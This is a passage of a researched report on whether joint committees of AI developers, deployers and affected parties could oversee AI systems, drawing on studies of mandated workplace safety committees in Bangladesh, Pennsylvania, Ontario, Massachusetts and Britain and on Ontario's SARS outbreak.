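# Can joint committees of developers and affected parties provide meaningful AI oversight?

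## What joint safety committees are and what an AI version would be

A joint safety committee is a standing body where managers and workers from the same workplace look for hazards, investigate accidents and press for repairs. Many countries require one by law once an employer has more than a set number of workers. The employer stays legally responsible for safety, and government inspectors keep their own powers. Similar bodies now exist or are under discussion for AI systems, bringing together the organisations that build or run a system and the people exposed to it. In this report, a joint committee is any standing body with defined tasks whose members include both those who run a hazardous activity and those exposed to it. A mandated committee is a joint committee required by law or a binding contract.

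### Why both sides sit together

The case for a joint safety committee starts with the fact that workers may know about hazards their managers don't. For example, a sewing-machine operator knows that the guard on her machine works loose by the afternoon, and that boxes block the back stairs whenever a big order is due. Her manager may not know about either problem, but controls the money and the schedule needed to fix them. She could complain alone, but at some risk to her job.

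The economist Laura Boudreau sets out the theory in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, a study of committees in Bangladeshi clothing factories. A committee can pool workers' concerns so that no one has to complain alone, and it gives managers a more credible way to respond. After an accident, it can investigate whether management met its safety obligations. Discussion may also lead to a solution that neither side would have found alone. Because the law backs the committee, workers may also gain some bargaining power over safety.

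Employers tend to dislike that last effect. Boudreau reports that Bangladeshi factory owners strongly resisted the committees because they saw them as a step toward collective bargaining and feared that workers' new leverage over safety would spread to wages. Committees also cost money to set up. Both points may help explain why factories had not formed them voluntarily and why governments resort to mandates.

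### The international standard

The main treaty on the subject is the *Convention (No.155) concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* (1981), which binds the countries that ratify it. It comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. The convention never uses the word "committee", but Article 20 makes co-operation between management and workers "an essential element" of safety arrangements. Article 19 requires employers to give workers' representatives adequate information on safety measures and to consult workers or their representatives on all aspects of safety connected with their work. In addition to this co-operation, the convention requires a system of inspection with adequate penalties (Article 9).

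The committee itself appears in a companion document that binds nobody, the ILO's *R164 Occupational Safety and Health Recommendation, 1981* (1981). Paragraph 12 calls for safety delegates, workers' committees or joint committees "where appropriate and necessary", and on a joint committee workers should have at least as many seats as the employer. (Safety delegates, or safety representatives, are workers who act for their colleagues on safety, often with legal powers of their own.) The paragraph then lists what these people need in order to do the work:

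- adequate information, and consultation before major new safety measures or changes to work processes
- access to every part of the workplace, and freedom to contact labour inspectors
- paid time for the role and for training
- protection from dismissal for what they do in it
- specialists to advise them on particular problems

The Recommendation provides for "appointment, in accordance with national practice" of worker members. This wording allows the indirect selection that Bangladesh uses. Boudreau describes the Recommendation as calling for elected worker members, which is stricter than the text.

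Laws of this kind are common. By 2015, 117 countries had legislation regulating the committees, according to ILO figures cited by Boudreau. The IOE's *Implementing a safe and healthy working environment* summarises for employers a later ILO count, which found provisions for them in 73 per cent of member states, or about 136 countries. The two counts may have used different methods. Only 76 countries had ratified the treaty itself, Convention 155, by March 2023, according to the ILO's *Implementing a safe and healthy working environment* (2023). Since June 2022 the ILO has treated a safe and healthy working environment as a fundamental right at work, which obliges every member state to respect and promote the principle whether or not it has ratified the convention. All these figures count laws, and a country can have the law without many working committees.

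### One legal model: Bangladesh

Bangladesh's parliament made safety committees mandatory in July 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed earlier that year and killed 1,134 people. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, the *Bangladesh Labour Rules 2015*. They are unusually specific and show how many choices go into designing a committee. The details here come from the 2015 text, which the government amended in February 2026, according to Global Law Experts.

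Every factory or industrial establishment with 50 or more workers must have a safety committee of six to twelve people. The maximum is six members for up to 500 workers, eight for up to 1,000, ten for up to 3,000 and twelve for anything larger. Employers and workers hold equal numbers of seats, and each committee serves for two years. If women make up at least a third of the workforce, they must fill at least a third of the workers' seats.

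The selection process is less equal than the division of seats. The owner or managing director picks the employer's members and the chair, while the union with bargaining rights picks the workers' members and the co-chair. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Who cares about workers safety Bangladesh* points out that most factories have no such union. In those factories, the workers' side of another joint body, the Participation Committee, makes the choice. Workers therefore do not normally vote for their safety committee members, but if nobody makes the nominations, the government's chief inspector must arrange an election.

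The committee must meet at least once every three months and keep written minutes that an inspector can ask to see. Between meetings it works through a checklist of risks, covering the building, machinery, electrical lines, chemicals and fire exits, and grades how serious each one is. It reports to the employer monthly or quarterly. Boudreau summarises this duty as a risk assessment at least once a quarter. If members find a defect or a breach of the law between reports, they must immediately make a written recommendation. Members may enter any part of the site, during or outside working hours, and the employer must give them time for the work during their shifts.

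After an accident, the committee investigates the causes, determines who was responsible and recommends how to prevent a repeat. It can also recommend treatment and compensation for the people hurt.

Under the *Bangladesh Labour Rules 2015*, if the employer takes no step on a committee's recommendation within seven working days, the committee may complain in writing to the inspectorate, which "shall take required legal measures". This is a link to outside enforcement, meaning an inspector, court, arbitrator or buyer who can penalise an operator for ignoring the committee or its legal duties. Another clause obliges the employer to carry out the committee's "decisions", as distinct from its recommendations. However, the committee decides unanimously or by majority, and each side has equal numbers, so the workers need at least one of the employer's members to vote with them. The Rules also bar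 the committee from raising an industrial dispute, so it cannot turn a safety complaint into a strike.

Bangladesh ratified Convention 155 in November 2025, as The Financial Express reported in *Bangladesh becomes first Asian country to ratify all 10 ILO fundamental instruments*. In April 2026, parliament passed labour law amendments that extend the mandate for safety committees from factories to all establishments with 50 or more workers, according to Nasim's *A Game Changer*. Nasim, a labour lawyer who sat on the country's Labour Reform Commission, expects the effect to depend heavily on new implementing rules and on enforcement.

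### Four levels of power

Two committees with the same membership and meeting schedule can differ greatly in what they can make an employer do. This power can be divided into four levels.

The lowest level is information. The employer must tell the committee what it is doing, but the committee can only discuss what it learns. A full information right is an enforceable claim to see documents, data, sites or systems, or to be told of a change before it happens.

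Consultation means the employer must also seek the committee's view, preferably while the plan can still change, but may then go ahead whatever the committee says. Most of what the ILO texts and the Bangladeshi model provide is consultation, with one important addition in the Bangladeshi model, where an inspector may follow up when an employer does nothing.

Agreement means that a change cannot go ahead until the committee consents or an outside body settles the matter. Works councils, elected employee bodies in several European countries, have this right on some subjects. Requiring agreement can also favour the employer. Under Article 19 of the ILO Convention, workers may bring in outside technical advisers only "by mutual agreement", so management can refuse an adviser.

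The highest level is stop power, the authority to halt an activity or system at once, before the operator agrees or a regulator rules. Workplace law gives a similar power to individuals more often than to committees. Article 13 of the Convention protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe to be an imminent and serious danger, and 68 per cent of ILO member states have such protection, according to a count summarised by IOE. Bangladesh has it too, and the Bangladesh Employers' Federation's *Self-Auditing Tools for the Employers* (2025) includes a question on whether the firm recognises a worker's right to refuse dangerous work. A refusal removes one worker from the danger but leaves the machine running for everyone else, and nothing in the 2015 Rules lets the Bangladeshi committee shut it down on its own authority.

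### Developers, deployers and affected parties

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks patients for urgent review. The software scores each patient based on their notes and test results, and each morning specialists work through the list from the highest score down. A patient whose illness appears in an unusual way may get a low score and wait for days.

The company that built the software is the developer. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on or for people. If the hospital later retrains the software on its own records, or otherwise changes it substantially, it also becomes a developer. The affected parties are the people whose work, health, rights or living conditions the system's use can change. They include the patients, most of whom will never use the software or know it exists, and the nurses and specialists whose workday now follows the list.

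In a factory, the employer runs the machine and can usually alter or replace it. The company that made the machine has no seat on the safety committee. Article 12 of the ILO Convention separately requires countries to ensure that makers check their products for danger and supply information on known hazards. A hospital using AI software is in a weaker position than the factory owner. Only the developer may know much of what a committee would want to know, such as what data it trained the software on, which patients the software tends to misjudge, and what the last update changed. The developer may also be able to alter the product long after the sale. A committee of hospital managers and patients could therefore have questions that none of its members can answer. This is the main argument for giving developers a seat, or at least a duty to respond.

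The affected parties' side of the committee is harder to copy. Hospital staff could choose members much as factory workers do, but patients have no shared employer or union, and many are patients for only a few weeks. The individual right to walk away does not carry over either, because patients cannot refuse a ranking they have not been told about.

The four levels also apply to an AI committee. With a right to information, the committee learns that a new version of the software goes live on Monday. With a right to consultation, it learns early enough to object, but the hospital can proceed anyway. If its agreement is required, the old version stays in use until the committee consents. With stop power, it can send the specialists back to the old paper list immediately.

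Proposals for AI bodies come in five main forms:

- A workplace task force brings an employer and its staff or their union together to review the AI tools in use at that organisation.
- An industry board brings employers' and workers' representatives from a whole sector together to set terms for many firms at once.
- A public-agency panel gives residents, benefit claimants or their advocates a role in reviewing the systems that a government body uses on them.
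- A company board sits inside or alongside a developer and reviews that company's own decisions.
- An advisory forum to a regulator gathers interested groups to advise the authority that enforces the rules, usually with no say over any single system.

Not all of these are joint committees. A company board of outside academics may do useful work, but if no affected parties sit on it, it is a different institution and the workplace evidence applies less to it.

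### When oversight counts as meaningful

Oversight is meaningful when someone can show that it changed decisions about a system and that those changes reduced harm. For the hospital, this means showing that managers did something they would not otherwise have done, such as rejecting an update or adding a manual check for patients whom the software tends to score too low. It also means showing that fewer seriously ill patients then waited too long.

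To provide meaningful oversight, a committee must change decisions, and those changes must improve outcomes. A hospital might respond to its committee by rewriting a leaflet, which is a changed decision that leaves the waiting list unchanged. Waits might also shorten because the hospital hired two more specialists for unrelated reasons, in which case the committee deserves no credit. Judging a committee's effect requires some comparison with what would have happened without it, which will be difficult for most AI bodies.

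Attendance records and minutes are much easier to collect, but they mostly show that meetings took place. On the Bangladesh Employers' Federation checklist, employers earn full marks for answering "yes" to whether a workplace with 50 or more workers has a committee. A symbolic committee, one that meets the formal requirements without changing decisions or hazards, would pass. Minutes can still help if they record who promised what and by when, but someone then has to go and see whether the repair happened.

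Satisfaction is also a poor substitute, because it can move in the opposite direction from safety. When Boudreau tested stronger committees in an experiment, safety improved slightly, but workers' job satisfaction fell slightly at first. The reverse could happen on an AI panel if members enjoyed courteous meetings but the system didn't change.

Even counts of harm can mislead, because a committee that works well may make people more willing to report injuries. The official number can then rise while the workplace gets safer. Better measures do not depend on people's willingness to report. In the hospital, one such measure would be how long patients who turned out to be seriously ill had waited.

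## Do mandated committees reduce injuries?

Mandated committees probably reduce injuries a little where they actually operate, but researchers have found little or no effect where committees exist mainly on paper. The evidence for both findings is limited. Boudreau's experiment in Bangladesh appears to be the only study that randomly chose which workplaces got a stronger committee. Other studies compare workplaces that differ in more than their committees, and their results conflict.

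### Why injury rates can mislead

One problem with comparing injury rates at workplaces with and without a committee is that a working committee may lead people to report more of their injuries. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records 40 of them. A committee then reduces the number of injuries to 85 and persuades people to record 60 per cent of them, or 51. Recorded injuries have risen by more than a quarter even though actual injuries have fallen by 15 per cent.

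Injury counts can also be distorted in the other direction. Boudreau cites work by Morantz and Mas, who found that workers report fewer injuries when reporting is more likely to bring punishment. A clean record may therefore mean that a factory is safe or that its workers are afraid to report injuries. An AI committee would have the same problem with error counts. If hospital staff start logging every urgent patient whom the ranking software placed too low, the error count goes up even if the software is getting better.

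The other problem is selection, because workplaces do not get committees by chance. A firm may set one up because accidents keep happening, which makes committees look useless or even harmful, or because its managers already care about safety, which makes committees look better than they are. These biases work in opposite directions but may not cancel out. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and anything else that a survey recorded, but surveys rarely record how seriously managers take safety.

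### The Bangladesh experiment

For several years after 2013, Bangladesh did little to enforce its committee law. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing companies including Walmart, Target and Gap, then decided to enforce it on its members' suppliers. A factory that failed the Alliance's programmes lost the right to sell to any member. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in this way over five and a half years.

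The Alliance always introduced its programmes in stages, so Boudreau could randomly choose which factories went first. During 2017, 41 factories entered the committee programme and 43 waited until the study was over. Together they employed nearly 92,000 people. The factories did not know they were part of an experiment.

In the programme, two managers and two workers from each committee received two days of training. The committee then drew up a plan with dates for everything the law required of it. For six months it had to send the Alliance evidence of each activity within two or three days. Alliance staff checked by phone and by visiting, and a factory that kept failing to send evidence moved closer to suspension.

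The experiment measures what happens when a powerful outsider makes an existing committee do its job; it did not compare factories with and without committees. Every factory needed a properly formed committee to enter, and at the first research visit all but one had such a committee, at least on paper. However, in 10 per cent of the factories the committee had never met, and only 15 per cent of committees had ever carried out a risk assessment.

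The research team visited each factory before the programme and again about five and ten months later. At each visit they interviewed workers and managers and checked documents. On the two later visits an assessor also walked the production floor with a safety checklist. Four factories dropped out, three of them because the Alliance suspended them over building repairs, which left 80 for the analysis.

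### What changed in the factories

After five months, compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the factories that had entered the programme, a clear but modest difference relative to how widely factories vary. Some 56 per cent of the strengthened committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The strengthened committees also met about twice a quarter, compared with a little more than once for the others.

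Boudreau's team concluded that even with the buyers watching, the committees in 13 of the 36 factories that had taken part by then had still not done a risk assessment. The Alliance's records showed an assessment for all 13. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

Boudreau measured worker safety in three ways that depend on reporting to different degrees. The least dependent was an index of observed safety and awareness, which rose by about 0.16 standard deviations, mostly because of improvements on the floor checklist. Workers were 9 to 18 per cent more likely to be using machines with proper guards and wearing the right protective equipment. This matters in a clothing factory, where more than two thirds of the injuries with a recorded description were to hands and fingers. The gains were small,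 but they appeared on nearly every item of the checklist.

Visits to the factories' own medical clinics were also 15 to 16 per cent lower in the strengthened group than in the comparison factories. In the comparison factories, 1.1 per cent of the workforce went to the clinic on an average day, so a factory with 1,000 workers would have about nine visits a day instead of eleven. The evidence for this difference is weak, because usable clinic logs came from only 62 factories and many were incomplete. Chance alone would produce a difference this large 7 to 10 per cent of the time, depending on the method.

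By contrast, injuries recorded in the official registers, which were available for 66 factories, rose by about a quarter. Minor injuries increased, while major ones fell slightly. None of these changes was statistically significant across the whole sample, so chance could easily account for them. The rise in minor injuries was significant only in better-managed factories.

Boudreau reasonably interprets this pattern as a sign of more reporting. Workers in the strengthened group were also 75 per cent more likely to tell her interviewers that they had had an accident. That alone could equally mean that there were more accidents, but the floor checks and clinic logs both point to fewer. A researcher with only the official registers might have concluded that the committees did nothing or made things worse.

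The committees had no visible economic cost for workers or owners. Wages and employment each changed by less than 2 per cent, well within the range of chance. Labour productivity did not fall detectably, and Boudreau could rule out a drop of more than about 3 per cent. Prices did not change among the 53 factories that exported directly.

It is less clear whether the safety gains lasted. By the ten-month visit, the buyers' intensive monitoring had been over for three or four months. Compliance was still 0.22 standard deviations higher, but the safety advantage had halved to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the benefit faded. The comparison factories had also been improving, perhaps because their managers knew that their turn was coming.

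### Better information, mostly in better-run factories

Boudreau found more support for better communication between workers and managers than for any other explanation of how a committee might make work safer. The strengthened committees' minutes were about 22 per cent longer and used phrases about action, such as "risk assessment", more often. Ordinary workers seemed more willing to raise safety concerns, although the estimates are imprecise. She also checked whether the two days of training or the writing of the plan explained the gains, and found no evidence that either did.

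Some details fit less well with the idea that workers gained more say. Worker members did not report participating more in meetings, so much of the extra discussion may have come from managers. Across the full sample, there was little sign that workers had gained influence over safety policy. On this evidence, a committee can bring modest improvements without much shift in power, provided that someone outside the factory insists that it meet and carry out inspections.

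The effect also varied widely between factories. Boudreau split the sample in half by how often managers held production meetings with workers, her measure of general management quality. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and 0.08 in the other, while the safety index rose by 0.23 and 0.06. The difference between the halves is statistically significant for compliance but not for safety.

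In the worse-managed factories, workers' job satisfaction fell while safety barely changed. Boudreau tentatively suggests that workers who were offered a committee and then saw it fail learned that their employer was unable or unwilling to keep its side of a bargain. By the ten-month visit, satisfaction in the better-managed factories was higher than in comparable factories, although this estimate is only marginally significant. This pattern is a problem for anyone designing a mandate, because mandates are most needed for employers who would not otherwise listen to workers.

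### Pennsylvania and the arithmetic of compliance

Since 1994 the US state of Pennsylvania has encouraged committees by giving firms with a certified committee a 5 per cent discount on workers' compensation insurance, which covers employees hurt on the job. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Certified Safety Committee Information*, the committee must meet every month, should include at least two people from each side, and must have been running for six months before the firm applies. Every year, a qualified trainer must teach all members how a committee works, how to inspect for hazards and how to investigate accidents.

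Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, examined whether firms that joined the program became safer. Larger firms, firms with higher injury rates and firms without unions were more likely to join. Because of this selection problem, a simple comparison would have set relatively dangerous firms against relatively safe ones. The researchers therefore estimated each firm's likelihood of joining from its characteristics and compared participants with non-participants that were similarly likely to join. Injury rates fell no faster at the participating firms than at the others.

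State audits of the committees help to explain why. Injury rates fell more at firms that followed the programme's rules well than at firms that followed them badly, and firms that trained their committee members as required had fewer injuries. But so many firms neglected the training and other requirements that the programme showed no overall effect. In a 2008 working paper with the same title, Liu, Burns and colleagues judged that the programme probably prevents injuries where firms carry it out.

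Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Pennsylvania. Imagine 100 firms with ten injuries each, or 1,000 in total. All of them set up a committee, but only 20 run it properly, and in those 20 injuries fall by 15 per cent. They now have 170 injuries between them instead of 200. The other 80 firms still have 800. The total has gone from 1,000 to 970, a fall of 3 per cent:

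0.20 × 15% = 3%

A 3 per cent fall in injuries is hard to detect. If injuries happen independently of one another, a yearly total of 1,000 will typically vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) through chance alone, which is more than the 30 injuries that the committees would have prevented. A larger sample would make chance matter less, but it would not correct errors that come from comparing firms that differ in other ways.

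The same 3 per cent could also arise if all 100 firms ran their committees properly and each had 3 per cent fewer injuries. More enforcement would then achieve little, and the design of the committees would need work. If instead a few firms get a large benefit, enforcing the rules on the rest could be worthwhile. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which firms complied, so an evaluation of AI committees would need to record whether each one actually met and received what the rules entitled it to.

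The experiment in Bangladesh provides a real example of such averaging. Its overall gain in compliance, 0.22, is the average of 0.36 in the better-managed half and 0.08 in the other half.

The Pennsylvania finding that trained committees are associated with fewer injuries is useful, but it cannot establish how much of the improvement the training caused, because nobody assigned firms to comply well or badly. A firm that trains its committee every year probably also maintains its machines and replaces worn equipment, and it might have become safer with no committee at all.

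### Ontario, Oregon and Massachusetts

The Canadian province of Ontario offers a better test of a mandate because it moved from voluntary to compulsory committees around 1980, and researchers could follow firms before and after the change. In *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees*, Lewchuk, Robb and Walters (1996) used the compensation board's records of lost-time accidents, those serious enough to keep someone off work, for individual firms from 1976 to 1989.

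The study found that the new system significantly reduced lost-time accidents where both management and workers had some sympathy for running safety jointly. Under the same law, requiring a committee appeared to make little difference where either side resisted. Lost-time accidents are harder to overlook than minor injuries such as a cut finger, so this measure is less sensitive to changes in reporting, though a manager can still discourage a worker from filing a claim.

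The result resembles the one from Bangladesh and has a similar weakness. Workplaces where managers and workers are willing to co-operate might have become safer anyway. However, Lewchuk and colleagues at least show that the average effect of a mandate is a poor predictor of its effect in a particular workplace.

Oregon made committees compulsory in 1991, and its inspection records cover the two years on either side of the change. Government enforcement of safety law became considerably stronger in unionised workplaces and barely increased in others. The records cover inspections and penalties, not injuries, so they cannot show whether workers became safer. They do suggest that a legal right to a committee is more useful to workers who are already organised, although unorganised workers are arguably the ones a mandate should help most.

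The most discouraging comparison comes from Massachusetts, where Boden, Hall and colleagues, in *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees*, studied 127 manufacturing firms. They found virtually no link between having a committee and either workers' complaints to the federal safety agency or serious violations found by its inspectors. Complaints are a poor measure of danger, since an effective committee might settle problems before anyone complains or give workers the confidence to complain more. Serious violations are more informative. The researchers also interviewed committee members at 13 of the firms, and firms where members considered the committee effective tended to have better records. Thirteen firms are too few to rely on, but the pattern again suggests that any benefit depends on how well a committee works, not just on having one.

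### A famous British figure

The debate in Britain long focused on one estimate by Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), who used data on 432 private manufacturing workplaces from a 1990 national survey. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where unions chose all the worker representatives on a safety committee. British authorities cited this as "over 50% fewer injuries" and used it to support policy.

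In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) tried to repeat the analysis with the same survey. They reconstructed nearly the same sample but got very different results. They found 5.1 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and 4.5 with the union-chosen committee, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The original analysis had too little data for its 42 variables, which included 19 industries and 11 regions. It covered 432 workplaces, and two of its eight types of safety arrangement had only 13 workplaces each. With groups that small, classifying a few workplaces differently can change the result. The original estimates also showed, oddly, a larger reduction in injuries for committees with no union-chosen members than for committees with some.

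Nichols and colleagues then simplified the analysis by reducing the industries to three groups and comparing management alone with any joint arrangement, including a worker representative without a committee. They repeated this with a later survey from 1998, which counted a wider range of injuries, so its injury rates are higher throughout.

| Analysis | Management alone (injuries per 1,000) | Joint arrangement (injuries per 1,000) | Difference |
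|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1990 survey, union-chosen committee | 10.6 | 4.9 | 54% lower |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1990 survey, same type of committee | 5.1 | 4.5 | 12% lower |
| Simplified model, 1990 survey, any joint arrangement | 3.4 | 2.9 | 15% lower |
| Simplified model, 1998 survey, any joint arrangement | 16.3 | 15.6 | 4% lower |
| 1998 survey, corrected for selection | 36 | 26 | 28% lower |

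The last row shows an attempt to correct for selection. At the time of the 1990 survey, only workplaces with a union had a legal right to demand a committee, and unions may be more common where work is dangerous. Nichols and colleagues replaced each workplace's actual arrangement with a prediction based on other information, including average pay. This made the estimated benefit large and statistically significant. But the method needs a predictor that affects injuries only through its effect on committees. Average pay is a doubtful choice because it also reflects the kind of work people do and how dangerous it is.

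Every estimate in the table favours joint arrangements, but the estimates range from 4 to 54 per cent, and most could be due to chance. Fenn and Ashby, whose work Nichols and colleagues discuss, also used the 1998 survey but found more reported injuries and illnesses where joint arrangements existed, which could mean either more harm or more reporting. Nichols and colleagues concluded only that safety should not be left to management alone, which few people would dispute.

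### What the reviews add

Literature reviews are generally more favourable than the most careful individual studies. In *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005) reported to Britain's safety regulator that the great majority of earlier studies linked joint arrangements with better performance. They added that the studies defined "better performance" differently and that many used unreliable measures. Many also came from countries with different laws, so their results might not apply in Britain.

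A later Canadian review of 31 studies found that effective committees tended to have adequate information and training, suitable members and the commitment of senior management. The most consistent factor was a broad, clear mandate backed by legal powers or a union. The reviewers found little tested detail on how to put any of this into practice and called for experiments.

That list of conditions is plausible and fits the findings from Ontario and Bangladesh, but it has the same weakness as the studies it draws on. A company whose senior managers are committed to safety would probably have fewer accidents even without a committee, so a correlation between commitment and low injury rates doesn't show what the committee contributed.

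Recent work has done little to fill the gap. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) covers 53 reviews of workplace safety measures, published since 2015. The underlying studies were often poor, and many had no objective measure of safety. Twelve reviews dealt with education and training, twelve with protective equipment and reducing exposure to hazards, and only two mainly with organisation and management. Committees had no category of their own. Boudreau's experiment therefore remains limited to one factory sector in one country, at a time when Rana Plaza was still fresh in people's minds and large buyers were unusually willing to apply pressure.

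### Deaths and disasters

The evidence is weakest for the worst outcomes. In Spain, elected staff representatives choose safety representatives, called "prevention delegates", from among themselves. These delegates are not a joint committee, so evidence about them bears on the question only indirectly. *The Role of the Unitary Prevention Delegates in the Participative Management* (Payá Castiblanque, 2020) analysed a 2009 survey of employers and safety managers at 5,147 workplaces. After adjustment for differences such as size and industry, workplaces with delegates had 36 per cent lower odds of having recorded a minor accident in the previous two years. For example, if 20 per cent of workplaces without delegates had recorded such an accident, the figure for workplaces with delegates would be about 14 per cent.

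Serious and fatal accidents were no less likely where delegates were present. But only 61 workplaces in the survey reported a serious accident and eight reported a death, so the survey could easily have missed a real benefit. It also covered a single period, so it cannot show whether accident rates changed after delegates arrived.

No one died at any of the factories in Boudreau's experiment, but this is weak evidence of the committees' effect. Labour organisations counted at least 128 deaths in Bangladesh's clothing industry in the year before Rana Plaza, among more than four million workers. At that rate, a group of 92,000 workers would have two or three deaths a year, or one or two in each half of the experiment. Even if stronger committees prevented half of all deaths, the two halves would differ by less than one death a year. An experiment would need many times more factories to detect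 that difference.

The effect of committees on disasters is even harder to measure, because most factories will never have one and a single disaster can kill more people than years of ordinary accidents. The same applies to AI systems whose worst failures are severe but rare. A committee's success in reducing everyday errors would not show that it could prevent the severe failures.

Boudreau used completed repairs as a partial substitute for counting building disasters. The Alliance's inspections had given each factory a list of structural, electrical and fire-safety repairs, and she checked how many it had finished. After five months, factories with stronger committees had made no detectable extra progress. The unfinished repairs were often expensive, and a committee may struggle to obtain the money in so short a time. A quarter of the factories also had little left to do, having already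 completed at least 90 per cent of their repairs. The committees had helped with machine guards and protective equipment, but there was no sign yet that they could speed up expensive building repairs.

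## Why committees become a formality

Some joint bodies end abruptly, as several AI ethics boards have, but a workplace committee can also remain in place for years after losing its influence. This decline can happen in five steps. The employer forms the committee only on paper, managers pick or dominate its members, the agenda shrinks to minor matters, recommendations go unanswered, and inspectors check nothing beyond the minutes. Researchers do not appear to have followed any single committee through all five steps. The evidence comes from different workplaces, mostly in Canada and the United States, and a committee can fail at any one step without going through the others.

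### A committee that staff barely know

Ontario has required committees since 1979. *Joint Committees* (Egarian, 1990) reports that a government survey of 3,000 of them in 1985 found very low compliance with the law. Marjorie Egarian worked for an American union and wanted to show that committees are no substitute for union action, so she had a reason to pick discouraging cases.

Ontario's hospitals later did better on the formal requirements. A survey of hospital committees by CREOD, an Ontario research centre on occupational disease, found that they generally complied, but the results left their effectiveness in doubt. Holness, Hayes and colleagues then held 19 focus groups and 22 interviews in three hospitals, and interviewed eight people from outside them, for *Joint health and safety committees* (2016). They found gaps in people's understanding of the committee's purpose, and some participants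 said it was not very visible in the hospital.

A nurse who has never heard of the committee will not tell it that a patient hoist keeps jamming. Its members then know little more than management already does.

### Equal seats, unequal members

Managers can control a committee by choosing its worker members, but they may not need to. At the 13 Massachusetts firms where Boden and colleagues interviewed committee members, unions appointed most of the worker members. But at six firms, the chair came from the personnel or industrial relations department. The researchers found no link between how members got their seats and how effective they thought the committee was, though a link could easily be missed in a sample of 13 firms.

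Facey, MacEachen and colleagues (2017) studied how committees work from day to day, using accounts from 54 people at three unionised Canadian workplaces in healthcare, hospitality and communications. They concluded that social and power relationships can produce inertia even where there is a union. A study of three workplaces cannot establish how common this inertia is, but it shows that a union and equal numbers of seats are not enough to prevent it.

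One likely reason is that worker members go back to working for the managers they have just disagreed with. Ferdosi (2026), in *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19*, notes earlier Ontario research in which employer dominance or the threat of reprisal weakened committees. The way people run the meetings may also not match the law. Walters and Wadsworth, whose work *Health and Safety Reps in COVID-19* discusses, suggest that European countries designed safety representation for two sides with different interests, while workplaces tend to run it as if everyone wanted the same thing. A member who keeps raising an unwelcome point can then look uncooperative.

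### Cheap problems and expensive ones

A committee's agenda tends to shrink to whatever its members can approve. Egarian describes this happening in New York State, where a union of more than 57,000 professional and technical employees negotiated a system of committees in 1985. More than 200 local committees met every quarter, inspected worksites and investigated accidents. Over 500 managers and 500 union members took a two-day course.

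Local managers could settle small matters but passed most of the serious and expensive ones to a state office, where the committee members had little influence. The state spent less than a third of the $900,000 that the latest agreement had set aside for health and safety. After five years, the recorded rate of illness and injury had risen to 15.3 per cent. Better reporting might explain some of that rise, so the unspent money is stronger evidence that the committees had become a formality.

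In Egarian's other example, a joint committee at garages run by the state of Massachusetts identified asbestos in brake linings as a serious hazard and organised training and new procedures. When the mechanics asked for protective equipment, the managers on the committee said there was no money. The mechanics then refused to work on brakes. Four months later, management installed enclosures in every garage to contain the asbestos, for a little over $15,000, and spent thousands more on respirators. Since the equipment cost so little, lack of money was probably not the only obstacle.

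Similarly, the stronger committees in Bangladesh did not detectably speed up expensive building repairs. A committee overseeing a hospital's patient-ranking software could face the same problem. The managers who attend could approve a new leaflet or an extra manual check, but changing the ranking might need the developer's agreement or a budget that nobody in the meeting controls.

An employer can also ignore a recommendation. *Worker Representation in the Regulation of Occupational Health* points out that Canadian governments gave committees only advisory roles when they made them compulsory in the 1970s and 1980s. Ontario now requires employers to reply in writing to a written recommendation within 21 days, but they don't have to agree to it. Workers can still show a written refusal to an inspector, which is useful if the inspector is willing to act on it.

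### Ontario's hospitals during SARS

The union that represented Ontario's inspectors told Egarian that the government had used committees to replace enforcement. Within a few years of the 1979 law, the province had cut the number of inspectors. Those who remained rarely issued orders and referred unsolved problems back to the committee, which had no power to solve them. The union had an interest in more jobs for inspectors, but a public inquiry later documented a similar pattern.

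The inquiry concerned severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a dangerous lung infection that reached Ontario in 2003. It infected 375 people there and killed 44. Health workers accounted for 169 cases (45 per cent), according to the SARS Commission's *Thirteen Essential Questions*. The Commission concluded that joint committees in the health system were generally not "fulfilling their intended roles and responsibilities".

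The failure was clearest with the N95 respirator, a mask that works properly only if it seals against the face. The law required hospitals to test the fit, but few people in the health system knew this. The SARS Commission's *Spring of Fear* (2006) cites a nurses' union survey in which only 5 per cent of respondents had received a fit test or training in protective equipment before the outbreak. One health worker wore the mask over a beard, another put tissue under it because of an allergy, and a third wore a surgical mask beneath it. All three caught SARS. A committee that regularly checked protective equipment would have had good reason to ask, well before 2003, who had been trained to use it.

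The inspectors could not make up for the committees' shortcomings. The Ministry of Labour employed 19 doctors in 1992 but had only three and a half doctors' posts left by 1996, according to the SARS Commission's *Ministry of Labour Sidelined*. None of the inspectors the Commission interviewed had ever inspected a health facility because of an infectious disease. During the SARS outbreak, the ministry mostly waited for complaints and often handled them by phone. When it received two complaints from an Oshawa hospital on 20 June, it referred them to the hospital's management and joint committee.

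Ontario's ministry did not begin inspecting SARS hospitals on its own initiative until 12 June, when the outbreak was nearly over. British Columbia's regulator had started in early April, according to the Canadian HR Reporter's *Commission on Ontario’s handling of outbreak found systemic failure*. British Columbia contained SARS better, which the Commission attributed partly to luck and partly to preparation. The Commission declined to guess whether earlier action by Ontario's ministry would have prevented illnesses or deaths. The episode shows that committees and inspectors can fail together when each relies on the other to deal with the problem, though it cannot show how many infections working committees would have prevented.

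### What California's inspectors looked for

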